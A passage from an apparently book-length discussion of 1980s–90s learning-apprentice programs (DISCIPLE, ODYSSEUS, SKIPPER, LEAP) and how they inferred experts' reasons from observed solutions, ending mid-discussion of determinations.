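One of the analogous solutions used neoprene, which also serves as a glue, and the expert accepted it. The lower bound had allowed only mowicoll, so DISCIPLE widened it as little as possible, to adhesives, the category that contained both glues.

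Another solution used adhesive tape, and the expert rejected it. This rejection was harder to accommodate because no choice among the existing categories could admit both glues and exclude the tape. In the arithmetic above, accepting neoprene rules out the conditions that mention mowicoll by name and leaves 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. All 48 also cover the tape, which is an adhesive and sticks to both parts, so rejecting it leaves none.

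DISCIPLE therefore needed a new kind of condition, based on a property of the materials. It used fluidity, which mowicoll and neoprene have but tape does not. The table shows how the condition on z, the adhesive, changed.

| After the expert has… | Lower bound on z | Upper bound on z |
|---|---|---|
| accepted the two links | mowicoll, and glues x and y | anything that glues x and y |
| accepted neoprene | any adhesive that glues x and y | anything that glues x and y |
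| rejected adhesive tape | any fluid adhesive that glues x and y | any fluid that glues x and y |

The final rule, in its broadest form, was:

z glues x ∧ z glues y ∧ z is fluid → to attach x to y, apply z to x and press x onto y

Its narrower form also required z to be an adhesive, and x and y to be the kinds of parts the expert had already approved.

Fluidity is a sensible requirement for a substance applied to a ring, but the rejection alone did not single it out. Suppose mowicoll and neoprene are both fluid, strong and resistant to heat, while the tape is none of these. Seven conditions would then admit the glues and exclude the tape, since a condition could require any one of the properties, any two, or all three. A dry adhesive film that an assembler bonds with a hot press is strong and withstands heat but is not fluid, so the conditions that require fluidity would exclude it and the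 others would admit it.

More test cases could narrow the seven down if the network contained materials with the right combinations of properties, but asking the expert was quicker. DISCIPLE asked the expert about the reasons it found, so "fluid" entered the rule as a confirmed reason. Otherwise it would have been an unchecked substitute, a difference that happened to separate two glues from one tape.

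### Using a rule that is not finished

The bounds still differed at the end. The upper one admitted any fluid that glues both parts, and the lower one admitted only adhesives. To decide between them, DISCIPLE would have needed to ask about a fluid that glues both parts but is not classified as an adhesive. If the network contained no such substance, the program could not construct a case to ask about.

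This did no harm at first, because the two versions of the rule gave the same answer for every substance in the program's network. Their answers could differ only after somebody extended the network, perhaps by adding a resin classified as a coating. Merging the bounds before then would have required a guess about how the expert would treat the resin. DISCIPLE kept both bounds, and so kept a record of the limits of what the expert had approved.

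Tecuci, Hieb and Dybala (1995), in *Building an Adaptive Agent to Monitor and Repair the Electrical Power System*, describe DISCIPLE-OPS, a later member of the DISCIPLE family that used such rules. It learned to repair the power supply of a simulated satellite by watching a human operator. When a fault matched the lower bound of a rule, the agent carried out the repair, which Tecuci and colleagues call routine. When the fault matched only the upper bound, the agent proposed the repair and the operator had to confirm it. If no rule applied, the operator supplied a repair and the agent learned a new rule from it.

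One rule applied when a current meter read low during the day and the switch between the meter and a power source was open. The repair was to cycle the switch. The rule's lower bound required the power source to be a solar array, while its upper bound allowed any power source. The agent would act by itself on a fault in the satellite's other solar array, because that case fell inside the lower bound. If the agent's network classed the battery as a power source, a similar fault there would match only the upper bound, and the agent would have to ask.

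This policy is only as safe as the lower bound. Tecuci and colleagues reason that a repair is correct whenever the lower bound matches, because that bound is narrower than the true condition. But they acknowledge that the bounds are only plausible, and that a program with an incomplete vocabulary may form a lower bound that covers cases where the action is wrong. The gluing rule had such a lower bound between the acceptance of neoprene and the rejection of tape, when the bound admitted any adhesive, including tape. If the job had come up then, a program following the satellite agent's policy would have used tape without asking.

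### Guessing a missing effect

Sometimes DISCIPLE's theory contained more than a network of facts but not enough for a proof. It described actions, with their required conditions and effects, but an effect was missing. In these cases, the program built as much of the proof as it could instead of searching for loose links between objects. It then proposed the effect that would complete the proof and prompted the expert to confirm it.

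Suppose the theory records that applying glue to a ring leaves it coated, and that pressing the ring onto the assembly brings the two into contact. It does not record that pressing a coated ring onto something attaches the ring. The program can then derive that the ring is coated and touches the assembly, and the task specifies that the ring should end up attached. The proof lacks only one step, and the simplest repair is to assume that pressing the coated ring onto the assembly attaches it.

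The partial proof makes this guess much better than one found by searching the network. It fixes what must be true before and after the missing step, so most of the theory's facts are irrelevant. A link such as "mowicoll glues the ring" suggests that glue is relevant to the solution. The repaired proof also gives a purpose for the pressing, which the weak-theory explanation did not.

Other guesses would also complete the proof. The ring might become attached because the glue dries, with pressing needed only to spread the glue evenly. An expert asked whether pressing a coated ring attaches it could reasonably say yes, since that is roughly what happens in the workshop. The program would then have no representation of drying, so its knowledge would not rule out moving the loudspeaker a second later.

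A false effect also does more harm than a link that the expert wrongly accepts as a justification. The link distorts one rule, but the false effect becomes part of the program's description of an action, which it can use to explain any later solution that includes that action. If the program had left the glue out of its guess and proposed that pressing alone attaches one part to another, the expert's "yes" would have led it to treat glue as unnecessary whenever parts are pressed together.

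### What the expert's "yes" established

In both variants the expert checked every reason that DISCIPLE proposed, so it based its rules on confirmed reasons. Whether the program learned the expert's own reason depends largely on what the expert was confirming.

DISCIPLE asked the expert whether a link justified the solution, not whether it was the reason for choosing it. As with the sturdy end table, an expert who used mowicoll because it was cheap could truthfully accept a link that had nothing to do with price. The accepted links explain why the solution works, but not why the expert preferred it to others that would also have worked.

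By accepting neoprene, the expert agreed that it would do, but had still chosen mowicoll. If there was a reason for that choice, it is missing from the final rule, in which the two glues are interchangeable. The analogy test was bound to have this result, because the expert was asked which substitutes were acceptable, and each acceptable one widened the rule and removed whatever had made the original choice special. This matters little to a user who wants a workable method of assembly, but it may matter a good deal to one who wants the loudspeaker made as the expert would make it.

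People also tend to agree with statements put to them. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group of Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked another group whether social conditions were more to blame, and about 57% agreed. An engineer has firmer knowledge of glue than a member of the public has of the causes of crime, and the expert in the gluing example did reject one link in three. But DISCIPLE drew all its proposals from facts it stored as true, which made them easy to accept.

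The program was also limited because it searched for relations between objects, such as one thing gluing another, and not for properties of a single object. Its first proposals therefore could not include the glue's fluidity, however important that was to the expert. Fluidity came up only because the program tried adhesive tape and the expert rejected it.

That depended on tape being in the network. If mowicoll and neoprene had been the only adhesives, DISCIPLE would have found no case for the expert to reject, and the rule would not have included fluidity. The rule would still have been right about every substance the program knew, so testing it on those substances would not have revealed the omission. Similarly, if all the known glues left the membrane undamaged, the program would never have learned that the expert cared about this or any other property they all shared.

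Protos's open questions did not have this defect, and Tecuci and colleagues moved closer to such questions with their satellite agent, DISCIPLE-OPS. Before it proposed anything, the agent asked the operator which observations had led to the repair. The operator stated three reasons, each a property of a single object: the meter read low, it was daytime, and the switch was open.

The agent searched its network for ways to connect them only after this. It proposed that the open switch was connected to the meter with the low reading, and the operator accepted. It then proposed that the meter was connected to a junction in the circuit, which the operator rejected as irrelevant. The operator accepted its third proposal, that the solar array was connected to the open switch. The resulting explanation combined what the operator had noticed with the relations that made it significant, and the operator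 had volunteered or approved each piece.

Oddly, the agent then set aside part of what the operator had said. To form the upper bound of its new rule, it kept the relations but replaced the values with variables, so "the reading is low" became "there is some reading" and "the switch is open" became "the switch is in some position". In principle, it could now propose cycling a closed switch. Because the lower bound kept the values, the agent would have asked before acting on such a case, but the operator would have had to reject the proposal to restore a condition stated at the outset.

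### Mistaken and conflicting experts

All of this assumes that the expert's solution was right. A program with a complete theory can catch some of an expert's mistakes, because it will probably fail to prove that a bad solution works and can then question it. DISCIPLE, with its weak theory, could not prove that good solutions worked either. A missing proof was therefore no evidence of a mistake, and DISCIPLE accepted whatever solution the expert gave.

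A wrong answer during the analogy tests would have been hard to undo. If the expert had accepted the adhesive tape by mistake, the program would have had to keep tape inside the lower bound from then on, and it could never have added "fluid" to the rule, since that would exclude a case the expert had approved. Version spaces generally have this weakness, because each answer permanently removes candidates, and a wrong answer may remove the correct condition. Later answers may then leave no candidate at all. That shows something is wrong, but the cause could also be a vocabulary that lacks the necessary term, as it was with the tape, when the expert had made no mistake.

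When two experts disagreed about how to solve a problem, DISCIPLE stored two rules, which kept each expert's accepted reasons attached to that expert's method. If one expert would glue the ring and another would fasten it with screws, a single compromise rule covering both methods would have to drop the reasons that made each one sensible.

The arrangement works less well when one expert thinks the other is wrong. An expert may prefer screws because glue fails in a damp room. The program would still have the first expert's rule and recommend glue for a loudspeaker going into a bathroom, because storing the second rule beside the first does not record the objection to glue. To capture that objection, DISCIPLE would have had to show each expert the other's solution, much as it showed them its own analogies, and look for an explanation of the rejection. It already had a way to use the rejection,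 because a colleague's rejected solution could have narrowed a rule in the same way as the rejected tape.

### The trials in manufacturing, chemistry and architecture

Besides working through the gluing example, Kodratoff and Tecuci tried DISCIPLE in manufacturing, chemistry and architecture. These trials tested whether one method could acquire rules in subjects with little in common. This was worth testing because many learning programs in the 1980s worked only in the subject they were built for, and DISCIPLE's basic procedure requires just a network of objects and relations and an expert willing to answer questions, not any facts about loudspeakers.

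The trials did not measure whether the reasons in the rules were the ones that had guided the experts. That would have required a record of the experts' reasons from before DISCIPLE suggested any. The experimenters could have asked each expert to explain a solution before DISCIPLE proposed its links, then counted how many of the accepted links the expert had already mentioned. They could also have added a few true but plainly irrelevant links to see how often experts accepted them.

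Tecuci and colleagues later wrote that the approach produces "validated" agents, because an expert checks and corrects how the agent solves problems. This checking validates the solutions the expert sees, but it gives weaker support to the reasons behind them. An expert may approve neoprene for its strength, for example, while the program's rule refers to its fluidity.

How much this matters varies between the three subjects. In inorganic chemistry, where the DISCIPLE systems learned about reactions, the expert predicts what will happen when substances meet. Nobody chooses the outcome, so a rule that gives the true cause of the reaction is good even if the expert had something else in mind. Manufacturing mixes physical constraints with choices about cost and convenience. An architect's decision can depend heavily on taste or on what a client wants, and many other designs would meet every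 physical requirement, so an architect who approves an analogous design may mean only that the building would stand up.

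## ODYSSEUS: repairing the theory so that the action makes sense

ODYSSEUS was a learning apprentice that watched a physician work through a patient's case and tried to explain each question the physician asked. If it found no explanation, it looked for a single medical fact that would have made the question sensible, tested that fact on past cases, and kept it if it passed. David Wilkins developed the program in the 1980s and described it in a doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship learning techniques for knowledge-based systems* (1987).

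DISCIPLE made a similar guess when it proposed a missing effect of pressing a coated ring, but it asked the expert whether the guess was right. ODYSSEUS accepted or rejected its guesses without asking anyone. This avoided interrupting the physician, but it also gave the physician no chance to object to a wrong guess.

The thesis calls apprenticeship the most powerful method human experts use to refine their expertise in subjects such as medicine. A student on a ward round learns partly from questions that seem out of place. If the consultant asks a patient with a headache about the heating at home, the student may work out that carbon monoxide can cause headaches. To do so, the student must already know that doctors ask questions to test possible causes, and ODYSSEUS needed the same background knowledge.

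### Strategy and medical facts

That knowledge came from NEOMYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing meningitis and diseases that resemble it. William Clancey and colleagues at Stanford had built it in the early 1980s by reworking an older program, MYCIN, for teaching students.

MYCIN was poorly suited to teaching because its rules mixed medical facts with decisions about what to ask and when. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it asked about alcoholism. The program did not include the reason for this order, which was that few children are alcoholics. A student could read the rule without learning either that fact or the general policy of skipping questions that other information makes pointless.

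NEOMYCIN stored the two kinds of knowledge separately. Its medical knowledge consisted of a classification of diseases, links between findings and diseases, and everyday facts about the world. Its strategy consisted of *metarules*, which mention no particular disease or symptom. In simplified form, one of them is:

Considering(h) ∧ EvidenceFor(f, h) ∧ Unknown(f) → Ask(f)

The rule is to ask about finding f when disease h is under consideration, f would be evidence for h, and it is not yet known whether the patient has f. Only the second condition is a medical fact, since the first and third describe the current state of the case.

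NEOMYCIN used such rules forwards to decide what to ask, while ODYSSEUS worked backwards from a question somebody else had asked to find conditions that would have led to it. According to the thesis, the work's main achievement was to show that an explicit strategy for a general class of problems, such as diagnosis, can help a program learn the facts of a particular subject, such as medicine. A mechanic who asks whether a car stalls when the engine is cold is following much the same strategy as the physician, with different facts.

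### Finding one missing fact

Suppose the physician is considering a brain tumour and asks whether the headache is worse in the morning. ODYSSEUS begins with Ask(morning headache) and works back through the metarule. It finds that a tumour is under consideration and that nobody has yet mentioned morning headaches. If its medical knowledge includes EvidenceFor(morning headache, tumour), the explanation is complete and the program has nothing to learn.

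If that link is missing, the program tries the other diseases under consideration and the other metarules. If none of them leads to the question, an explanation failure has occurred, and the first stage, detection, is complete.

In the second stage, ODYSSEUS looked for a repair by using the points where the proofs had failed, rather than adding every possible fact in turn and checking whether the question now made sense. If a proof had failed at a condition about the state of the case, for example because the disease in question was not under consideration, ODYSSEUS abandoned that proof and tried another. If it had failed at a medical fact, the program added the fact temporarily and continued. If the proof then succeeded, the added fact became the proposed repair.

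This greatly narrows the search. A knowledge base with 300 findings and 50 diseases has 15,000 possible links between a finding and a disease. The physician's question fixes the finding, which leaves 50 links. If only three diseases are under consideration, three links remain.

The method assumes that only one fact is missing. Suppose the program knows neither that morning headaches suggest raised pressure in the skull nor that tumours raise that pressure. Adding either fact alone would not complete the chain of reasoning, but the program could still complete a shorter explanation by linking morning headaches directly to tumours. That link would help with diagnosing tumours, but it would leave out the pressure, which the physician may have had in mind and which would also have connected the headaches to other diseases.

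### The five tests

In the third stage, ODYSSEUS decided whether to keep the proposed fact. When the fact was a rule connecting a finding to a disease, ODYSSEUS applied five tests.

| Test | What the rule had to do | A rule that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Have few conditions | One that requires six separate symptoms |
| Strength | Predict the disease well when its conditions hold | One whose patients have the disease no more often than anyone else |
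| Generality | Apply to enough patients | One that fits a single patient in the library |
| Overlap with other rules | Differ enough from existing rules in the patients it picks out | One that picks out almost the same patients as an existing rule |
| Uniqueness | Add something the knowledge base lacks | A repeat of an existing rule |

Stronger rules are often less general. Suppose a library of 100 patients includes 20 with double vision, and 8 of those 20 had a particular kind of bleeding around the brain, compared with 4 of the other 80. Double vision is then quite strong evidence of the bleeding, which occurred in 40% of patients with double vision and 5% of those without it. A rule that also required a stiff neck and a sudden onset might fit only two patients, both of whom had the bleeding. That rule would look perfect, but two patients are too few to justify much confidence in it.

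The overlap test matters because of how expert systems of that period combined evidence. MYCIN gave each rule a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. If two rules supported the same disease with factors a and b, the combined support was a + b(1 − a), which treats the rules as separate evidence. Suppose vomiting, blurred vision and morning headaches each support a tumour with a factor of 0.4. A patient with all three gets a combined score of 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, which ranks the tumour above another disease supported by a single rule with a factor of 0.7. But all three symptoms may come from the same raised pressure, in which case the program has counted one piece of evidence three times. With only one of the three rules, the tumour would have scored 0.4 and ranked below the other disease.

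Wilkins called a knowledge base *sociopathic* if each of its rules is good by itself but the whole would perform better with some of them removed. The thesis argues that existing techniques for reasoning under uncertainty lead to such knowledge bases. Testing rules for overlap helps but can't entirely prevent the problem, because several rules may each overlap too little to fail the test and still combine to cause a serious error. An apprentice that learns one fact at a time is particularly vulnerable, since a fact that was harmless when the program accepted it may become harmful as more are added.

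All five tests check the rule's quality as medical knowledge or its fit with the rest of the knowledge base, and none checks what the physician was thinking. If double vision is good evidence for two diseases, rules linking it to each can both pass, whichever disease the physician had in mind.

### Blaming the medical knowledge

Whenever an explanation failed, ODYSSEUS assumed that its medical knowledge was at fault, never its strategy or the physician.

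The assumption made learning possible, because without it the program would have had to decide what kind of fault it had found before looking for a repair. It was also fairly reasonable. NEOMYCIN's designers had studied diagnostic strategy closely, and a few dozen metarules may cover most of what physicians do, whereas nobody expects a medical knowledge base to be complete.

But physicians also ask questions for reasons other than diagnosis. They may ask about allergies before prescribing a drug, or about work and family to put a nervous patient at ease. If ODYSSEUS lacked a metarule for such a question, it would look for a disease that the answer could be evidence for. Suppose a physician asks a patient with a headache about her job, just to make conversation. The program might propose that office work is evidence for migraine. If office workers in the library happened to have migraine more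 often than other patients, the rule could pass the tests, even though the physician's question had nothing to do with diagnosis.

Wilkins also intended the method for teaching. The thesis describes ODYSSEUS as the first demonstration that a single technique can transfer expertise both into and out of an expert system. In a tutoring program, the student asks the questions, and a question that the program can't explain may reveal a mistaken belief. If a student asks about a patient's diet while considering a tumour, the missing link between diet and tumours is something the student may believe. A tutor would want to find and correct that belief rather than add it to the program's medical knowledge.

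In both settings, the search produces a fact that would make sense of the question if the person believed it. A tutor needs to know whether the person does believe it, but to improve an expert system, Wilkins tested whether the fact was true.

### The headache case

One consultation that Wilkins published shows the difference. The physician asked for facts about a 41-year-old woman with a headache, and the answers came from a real hospital file. The physician also gave a focus for each question, meaning the disease or group of diseases it concerned. These are the first six questions.

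| Question | Answer | Physician's focus |
|---|---|---|
| How long has the headache lasted? | 7 days | Tumour |
| Does it come in episodes? | No | Tumour |
| How severe is it? | 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Tumour |
| Are there visual problems? | Yes | Subarachnoid haemorrhage |
| Is there double vision? | Yes | Subarachnoid haemorrhage, tumour |
| What is the temperature? | 98.7 °F | Infectious process |

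Subarachnoid haemorrhage is bleeding into the space around the brain. Like a tumour, it can affect the nerves that move the eyes and so cause double vision. The patient's temperature was normal, and the physician eventually diagnosed migraine.

Another of Wilkins's figures shows how ODYSSEUS would complete a failed explanation of why a physician asked about a visual symptom. In this explanation, the physician is testing for acute meningitis, and the missing fact is that the symptom is evidence for that disease. The link makes medical sense, since many people with meningitis find bright light painful. But acute meningitis is usually an infection. In the consultation above, the physician asked about vision while considering a haemorrhage and then a tumour, and turned to infection only later, when asking about temperature.

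If the second figure explains a question from the first, ODYSSEUS found a different reason from the physician's. This inference rests only on comparing the two figures, and Wilkins may have drawn them from different cases or chosen the meningitis link simply to show how the search works.

The figures also don't show whether ODYSSEUS used the physician's focus to choose among explanations, which could change which repair it chose. Suppose the program was considering haemorrhage, tumour and meningitis but had no link from visual problems to any of them. Adding any one of the three links would explain the physician's question equally well. If the program used the focus, it would keep only the link to haemorrhage, because the physician had said that was the disease in question. Without the focus, it would have to choose by the five tests, and it might choose the link to meningitis just because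 the library contained more patients with meningitis.

Another explanation for the question about double vision involves no disease. The patient had just reported visual problems, and the physician may have wanted to know what kind. NEOMYCIN's strategy included such follow-up questions. The missing fact could therefore be that double vision is a kind of visual problem. This is true, but adding it would not improve the program's knowledge of haemorrhages.

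The choice among these facts affects later patients. If the program learns only that visual problems suggest meningitis, then when the next patient has a sudden headache and double vision, it will rate meningitis a little more likely and haemorrhage, which is an emergency, no more likely. If it learns the link to haemorrhage, it will consider haemorrhage, the disease that worried the physician.

The focus was probably the best evidence ODYSSEUS had of the physician's reasons. If the physician gave it along with each question, it was closer to thinking aloud than the explanations Protos collected after a diagnosis, and it took only a word or two. But it gave only part of the reason, because "subarachnoid haemorrhage" names the disease without saying how vision bears on it. The physician might have been thinking of pressure on a nerve or of bleeding inside the eye, which sometimes accompanies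 a haemorrhage around the brain. ODYSSEUS could still have used the focus to pick the disease and the library to judge how strong the link was.

### Results on 112 patients

Wilkins evaluated the method on 112 patients with neurological diseases. The expert system initially diagnosed 32 of them correctly (29%), and correcting its existing rules raised this to 62 (55%). Wilkins then compared two ways of adding missing knowledge, each starting from the corrected rules. Case-based learning, which used solved cases instead of the questions an expert asked while working, raised the number to 68 (61%). Apprenticeship learning raised it to 73 (65%).

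The overall improvement from 32 to 73 correct diagnoses is impressive, but only 11 of the 41 additional ones, about a quarter, came from apprenticeship. The other 30 came from correcting the existing rules. That gain supports the assumption that medical knowledge is at fault, since it shows that at least a large part of the trouble lay in the rules.

After watching the physician diagnose only two cases, ODYSSEUS added ten pieces of knowledge and diagnosed eleven more cases correctly than before, roughly one for each addition. That is a good result for so little of the physician's time. The improvement outweighed any harm caused by interactions among the new rules.

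The advantage over case-based learning is less certain, because it amounts to five patients. Suppose the apprenticeship version alone was right about those five, and the two versions did equally well on every other patient. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either method, all five would favour the same one about one time in sixteen. If the methods had disagreed about more patients, with some disagreements favouring case-based learning, chance would be an even more likely explanation.

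### Testing rules and scoring the program on the same patients

The strength and generality tests require a library of solved cases. Wilkins's library seems to have held 115 cases, of which the evaluation used 112. If ODYSSEUS tested its rules on the whole library, then nearly all the cases used to decide whether to keep a rule were also used to measure how well the program performed with it.

This would make the scores too high, because a rule can pass by chance. Suppose a disease affects one patient in ten, and a finding that has nothing to do with the disease appears in ten patients in the library. The chance that at least four of the ten have the disease is about 1.3%. But if a program tests 1,000 such useless links, about 13 will look at least that strong. They will tend to improve its diagnoses of the patients in the library but not of other patients.

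Watching an expert gives some protection against this, which may be the best argument for Wilkins's method. If a physician's questions lead the program to test only 20 links, and all of them are useless, the expected number of false successes is about 0.26 (20 × 0.013), compared with 13 in the blind search. Most of the 20 probably won't be useless, because a physician chose the finding and the program chose a disease that was under consideration. The expert's question therefore supplies information that the library lacks, even if the program infers the wrong reason for it.

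The overlap probably affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between the two learning methods, since both methods could benefit from it. The rise from 32 to 62 may also be partly due to the overlap if the corrections relied on the same patients. Testing on patients who were not used in the rule tests or the corrections would have shown how much of each improvement carried over to new patients.

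### Why "plausible" is weaker than "my reason"

The physician whom ODYSSEUS had watched reviewed the ten pieces of knowledge and judged all but one medically plausible. The exception was a rule linking aphasia (the loss of the ability to use or understand language) to brain abscess. The rule had passed the program's checks.

Nine out of ten is encouraging if the aim is good medical knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence that ODYSSEUS had worked out why the physician asked the questions. A physician who finds it plausible that visual problems are evidence for meningitis means that the link could be true, and might say the same about haemorrhage, tumour and migraine. So in the headache case, the physician could have called every candidate plausible, including the ones that were not reasons for asking the question.

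DISCIPLE at least asked its expert about a particular solution. ODYSSEUS's physician could judge plausibility without considering any particular question from the two cases. The review therefore confirmed the ten items as facts about medicine, but it did not check whether they described the physician's thinking. Some of them may well have done so.

As in the DISCIPLE trials, it would have helped to ask for the expert's reasons first and to mix in decoys, such as true links between the same findings and other diseases. If the physician had also called nine in ten of the decoys plausible, the original score would show only that the program had good medical facts to choose from.

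### Learning from a mistaken physician

The physician misdiagnosed one of the two watched cases. ODYSSEUS could still learn from that case, even though it never treated the physician as mistaken, because it learned from the physician's questions, and a doctor can ask sensible questions and still reach a wrong diagnosis. A physician who suspects a tumour and asks about morning headaches reveals a sound medical link between the two, whether or not the patient has a tumour.

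The danger is greater if the error came from a false belief. Suppose a physician wrongly thinks that a certain rash is evidence for a tumour, asks about the rash and then diagnoses a tumour. ODYSSEUS might propose that link, but the library would probably show no connection, so the link would fail the test for strength. The program would then have found the physician's real reason and discarded it, which is the right decision for a program meant to diagnose patients.

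But the physician's question about the rash would still be unexplained, and the program might keep searching. If meningitis is also under consideration, the program could propose that the rash is evidence for meningitis. This is true of some rashes, so the proposal might pass the tests. ODYSSEUS would then have an explanation that is medically correct but wrong about why the physician asked. The better the tests are at removing false beliefs, the more often a program like this will attribute a good reason to an expert who acted on a mistaken one.

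### Clues from the order of the questions

The order in which a physician asks questions is also evidence of the reasons for them. If the physician in the headache case had asked about vision straight after temperature and a stiff neck, the question would naturally seem linked to meningitis. But the physician asked it after three questions about a tumour and before any about infection, which makes that link less plausible. An apprentice that examines each question separately can't use this evidence.

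Donoho and Wilkins (1994), in *Exploiting the Ordering of Observed Problem-Solving Steps for Knowledge Base Refinement*, asked what further information the order of an expert's problem-solving steps contains, how a program can use it to find and repair faults in a knowledge base, and what the program has to assume about the expert. They built an apprentice called SKIPPER and tested it in audiology, the field in which Protos had learned.

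The last question matters because the order is informative only if the expert follows a consistent policy. Suppose an apprentice program assumes that experts ask the most informative question first. If an expert asks about noise exposure before asking for a reflex measurement that the program ranks as more useful, the program can infer that it has underrated noise exposure. That inference is wrong if the expert was following a printed form or leaving expensive tests for last. The error would be hard to detect because the order would still look regular.

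ODYSSEUS also relied on assumptions about its expert, but Donoho and Wilkins asked how much such assumptions matter. An apprentice could check some of them with little effort by predicting the expert's next few questions under each assumed policy and seeing which policy gives the most accurate predictions.

### A pilot's assistant that had to share the pilot's goals

Levi, Shalin and Perschbacher also used actions that a program could not explain to find gaps in its knowledge. *Identifying Knowledge Base Deficiencies by Observing User Behavior* (1989) describes how they applied explanation-based learning to refine and complete the knowledge base of software that assists pilots. When the pilot did something unexpected, the program tried to explain it, and the developers used that attempt to guide their search for what the knowledge base lacked.

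The pilot's assistant closely resembled ODYSSEUS, but the two programs needed explanations for different purposes. ODYSSEUS was improving a system that would diagnose patients by itself, so a true medical link was useful whatever had prompted the question. The pilot's assistant had to work alongside the person it was watching. Levi and colleagues say it therefore had to represent actions and goals as the user did, or it could not coordinate its activity with the user's.

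A substitute reason is more harmful in those circumstances. Suppose a pilot descends sharply to avoid radar, but the assistant concludes that the aim was to escape icing. Both explanations fit the descent, and the assistant would be right that descending into warmer air can clear ice from the wings. But it might then recommend climbing once the risk of ice had passed, which would take the aircraft back into view of the radar. A test like the medical ones in ODYSSEUS would not catch this mistake, because past flights could confirm that descending helps against ice but not that this pilot was worried about ice.

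Levi and colleagues also identified a second problem, which Wilkins's assumption had set aside. If the explanation-based learning system's own knowledge base is faulty, the system may fail to explain an ordinary manoeuvre and wrongly report a gap in the assistant's knowledge of flying. They wanted to refine both the assistant's knowledge and the system's. They presented an approach to finding gaps in the assistant's knowledge, but offered only some comments on refining the system's.

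## LEAP and a calendar assistant: partial theories and repeated choices

LEAP was a learning apprentice for circuit design. It could completely explain a designer's step by proving that the circuit was correct, but the proof did not show why the designer had preferred that circuit to another correct one. This gap differed from the one in ODYSSEUS, which learned when it could find no explanation for a physician's question.

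LEAP worked inside VEXED, a program for designing digital circuits. The user started from a description of what a circuit should do and divided it, step by step, into smaller parts. VEXED suggested ways to carry out each step, and the user could choose one or draw something else. If the user drew something else, LEAP treated that step as a training example.

Suppose a designer needs a circuit whose output is true when at least one of the inputs a and b is true and at least one of c and d is true. In logical notation, this is (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d). The obvious circuit has two OR gates feeding an AND gate. The designer instead uses three NOR gates, each of which gives "true" only when both its inputs are false. One takes a and b, another takes c and d, and the third takes the outputs of those two. LEAP could check the result with the laws of logic:

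¬(¬(a ∨ b) ∨ ¬(c ∨ d)) = ¬¬(a ∨ b) ∧ ¬¬(c ∨ d) = (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d)

The first step uses De Morgan's law, by which "not (p or q)" means the same as "not p and not q". The next step cancels the double negations. Neither step depends on what a, b, c and d stand for, so LEAP could replace them with variables and keep the general rule that three NOR gates implement any function of the form (w ∨ x) ∧ (y ∨ z).

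These are the best conditions for explanation-based learning, because the theory is complete and the proof is certain. But LEAP could prove just as easily that the obvious circuit is correct. It could therefore add the NOR circuit to VEXED's list of options but had no grounds for ranking them, and VEXED left the choice to the user.

The designer may have wanted to save transistors. VEXED designed circuits in nMOS, a chip technology in which a two-input NOR gate takes three transistors. An OR gate takes five, three for a NOR gate and two for an inverter, and an AND gate also takes five. The obvious circuit therefore needs fifteen transistors and the NOR circuit nine. A third correct circuit, which combines all four inputs in a single gate followed by an inverter, needs only seven. A designer who knew about it and still chose the NOR gates must have cared about something else. One possible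 reason is that the combined gate passes current through two transistors in a row, which slows it down unless the transistors are larger. Another is that the designer already had a tested layout for NOR gates.

*An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), by Sridhar Mahadevan, Mitchell and colleagues, described a later version of LEAP that learned preferences as well as correct circuits. It used a partial theory of cost, which included statements called determinations.

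### When one case is enough

A determination specifies which features decide the answer to a question, but not what the answer is. Davies and Russell worked out the logic of determinations in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987). They wanted to know when a program may draw a conclusion about one thing from a single similar thing.

In their example, Bob and John own 1982 Mustangs of the same model with the same engine. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but we can't infer the colour of Bob's car from the fact that John's is red. Both arguments rely on a single example and the same similarity between the cars, so neither the number of examples nor the amount of similarity can explain why one argument is good and the other bad.

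Davies and Russell concluded that the good argument depends on unstated background knowledge. This knowledge must be strong enough to make the conclusion follow, but it must not imply the conclusion before anyone has looked at John's car, or the example would be redundant. The rule "every car of this type is worth $3,500" is strong enough but makes the example redundant.

A determination meets both requirements. In its simplest form, "P determines Q" means that if two cases agree on P, they agree on Q:

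∀x, y: P(x) = P(y) → Q(x) = Q(y)

P can be a list of features. For example, a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year together determine its value, and a person can know this without knowing the price of any car.

The general definition also covers questions with a yes-or-no answer and more complicated descriptions. If P(x, v) means that case x has description v, and Q(x, w) means that it has outcome w, then P determines Q if and only if:

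∀v, w: [∃x: P(x, v) ∧ Q(x, w)] → [∀x: P(x, v) → Q(x, w)]

In words, if any one case with description v has outcome w, then every case with description v has outcome w. The formula justifies the step a program must take to learn from one example. An ordinary rule is a special case of a determination, because if P implies Q, all cases with P have the same value for Q.

### Finding Jack's language

Davies and Russell illustrate the procedure with a program that has to find Jack's native language. Its database contains these facts:

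| Person | Nationality | Sex | Height | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | UK | Male | 6 ft | ? |
| Giuseppe | Italy | Male | 6 ft | Italian |
| Jill | UK | Female | 5 ft 10 in | English |

The program also has the determination that nationality determines native language, except for the Swiss. To infer Jack's native language, it first finds this determination. It then looks up Jack's nationality, finds Jill, who shares it, and copies her language without examining sex or height. A program that looked for the most similar person would have chosen Giuseppe, who matches Jack on two of three features, and concluded that Jack speaks Italian.

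If the program keeps the result in general form, it has learned from one case the rule that people from the UK have English as their native language. Its theory did not imply this rule and would have been equally consistent with Jill speaking Portuguese. Davies and Russell see this as the advantage over explanation-based learning, because the example supplies a fact that the theory lacked.

The conclusion can be false if the determination has exceptions. Davies and Russell acknowledge that theirs has a few, including the UK, where some people grow up speaking Welsh. If Jill had been one of them, the program would have concluded by the same valid steps that Jack's native language was Welsh. A program that learns by induction would eventually find that most British people in its database speak English, but one that relies on a determination stops at the first suitable case.

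### Learning a preference between correct circuits

Determinations suit an apprentice like LEAP because an engineer may know what affects a circuit's cost without being able to calculate it. Mahadevan (1989), in *Using Determinations in EBL*, proposed them as a solution to the problem of incomplete theories.

To see how one could work in circuit design, suppose that the partial theory contains the following determination: the function to be implemented and the chip technology determine which of the available circuits is cheapest. The program then watches the designer implement (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) in nMOS with three NOR gates. If it assumes that the designer picked the cheapest circuit, it can derive a preference:

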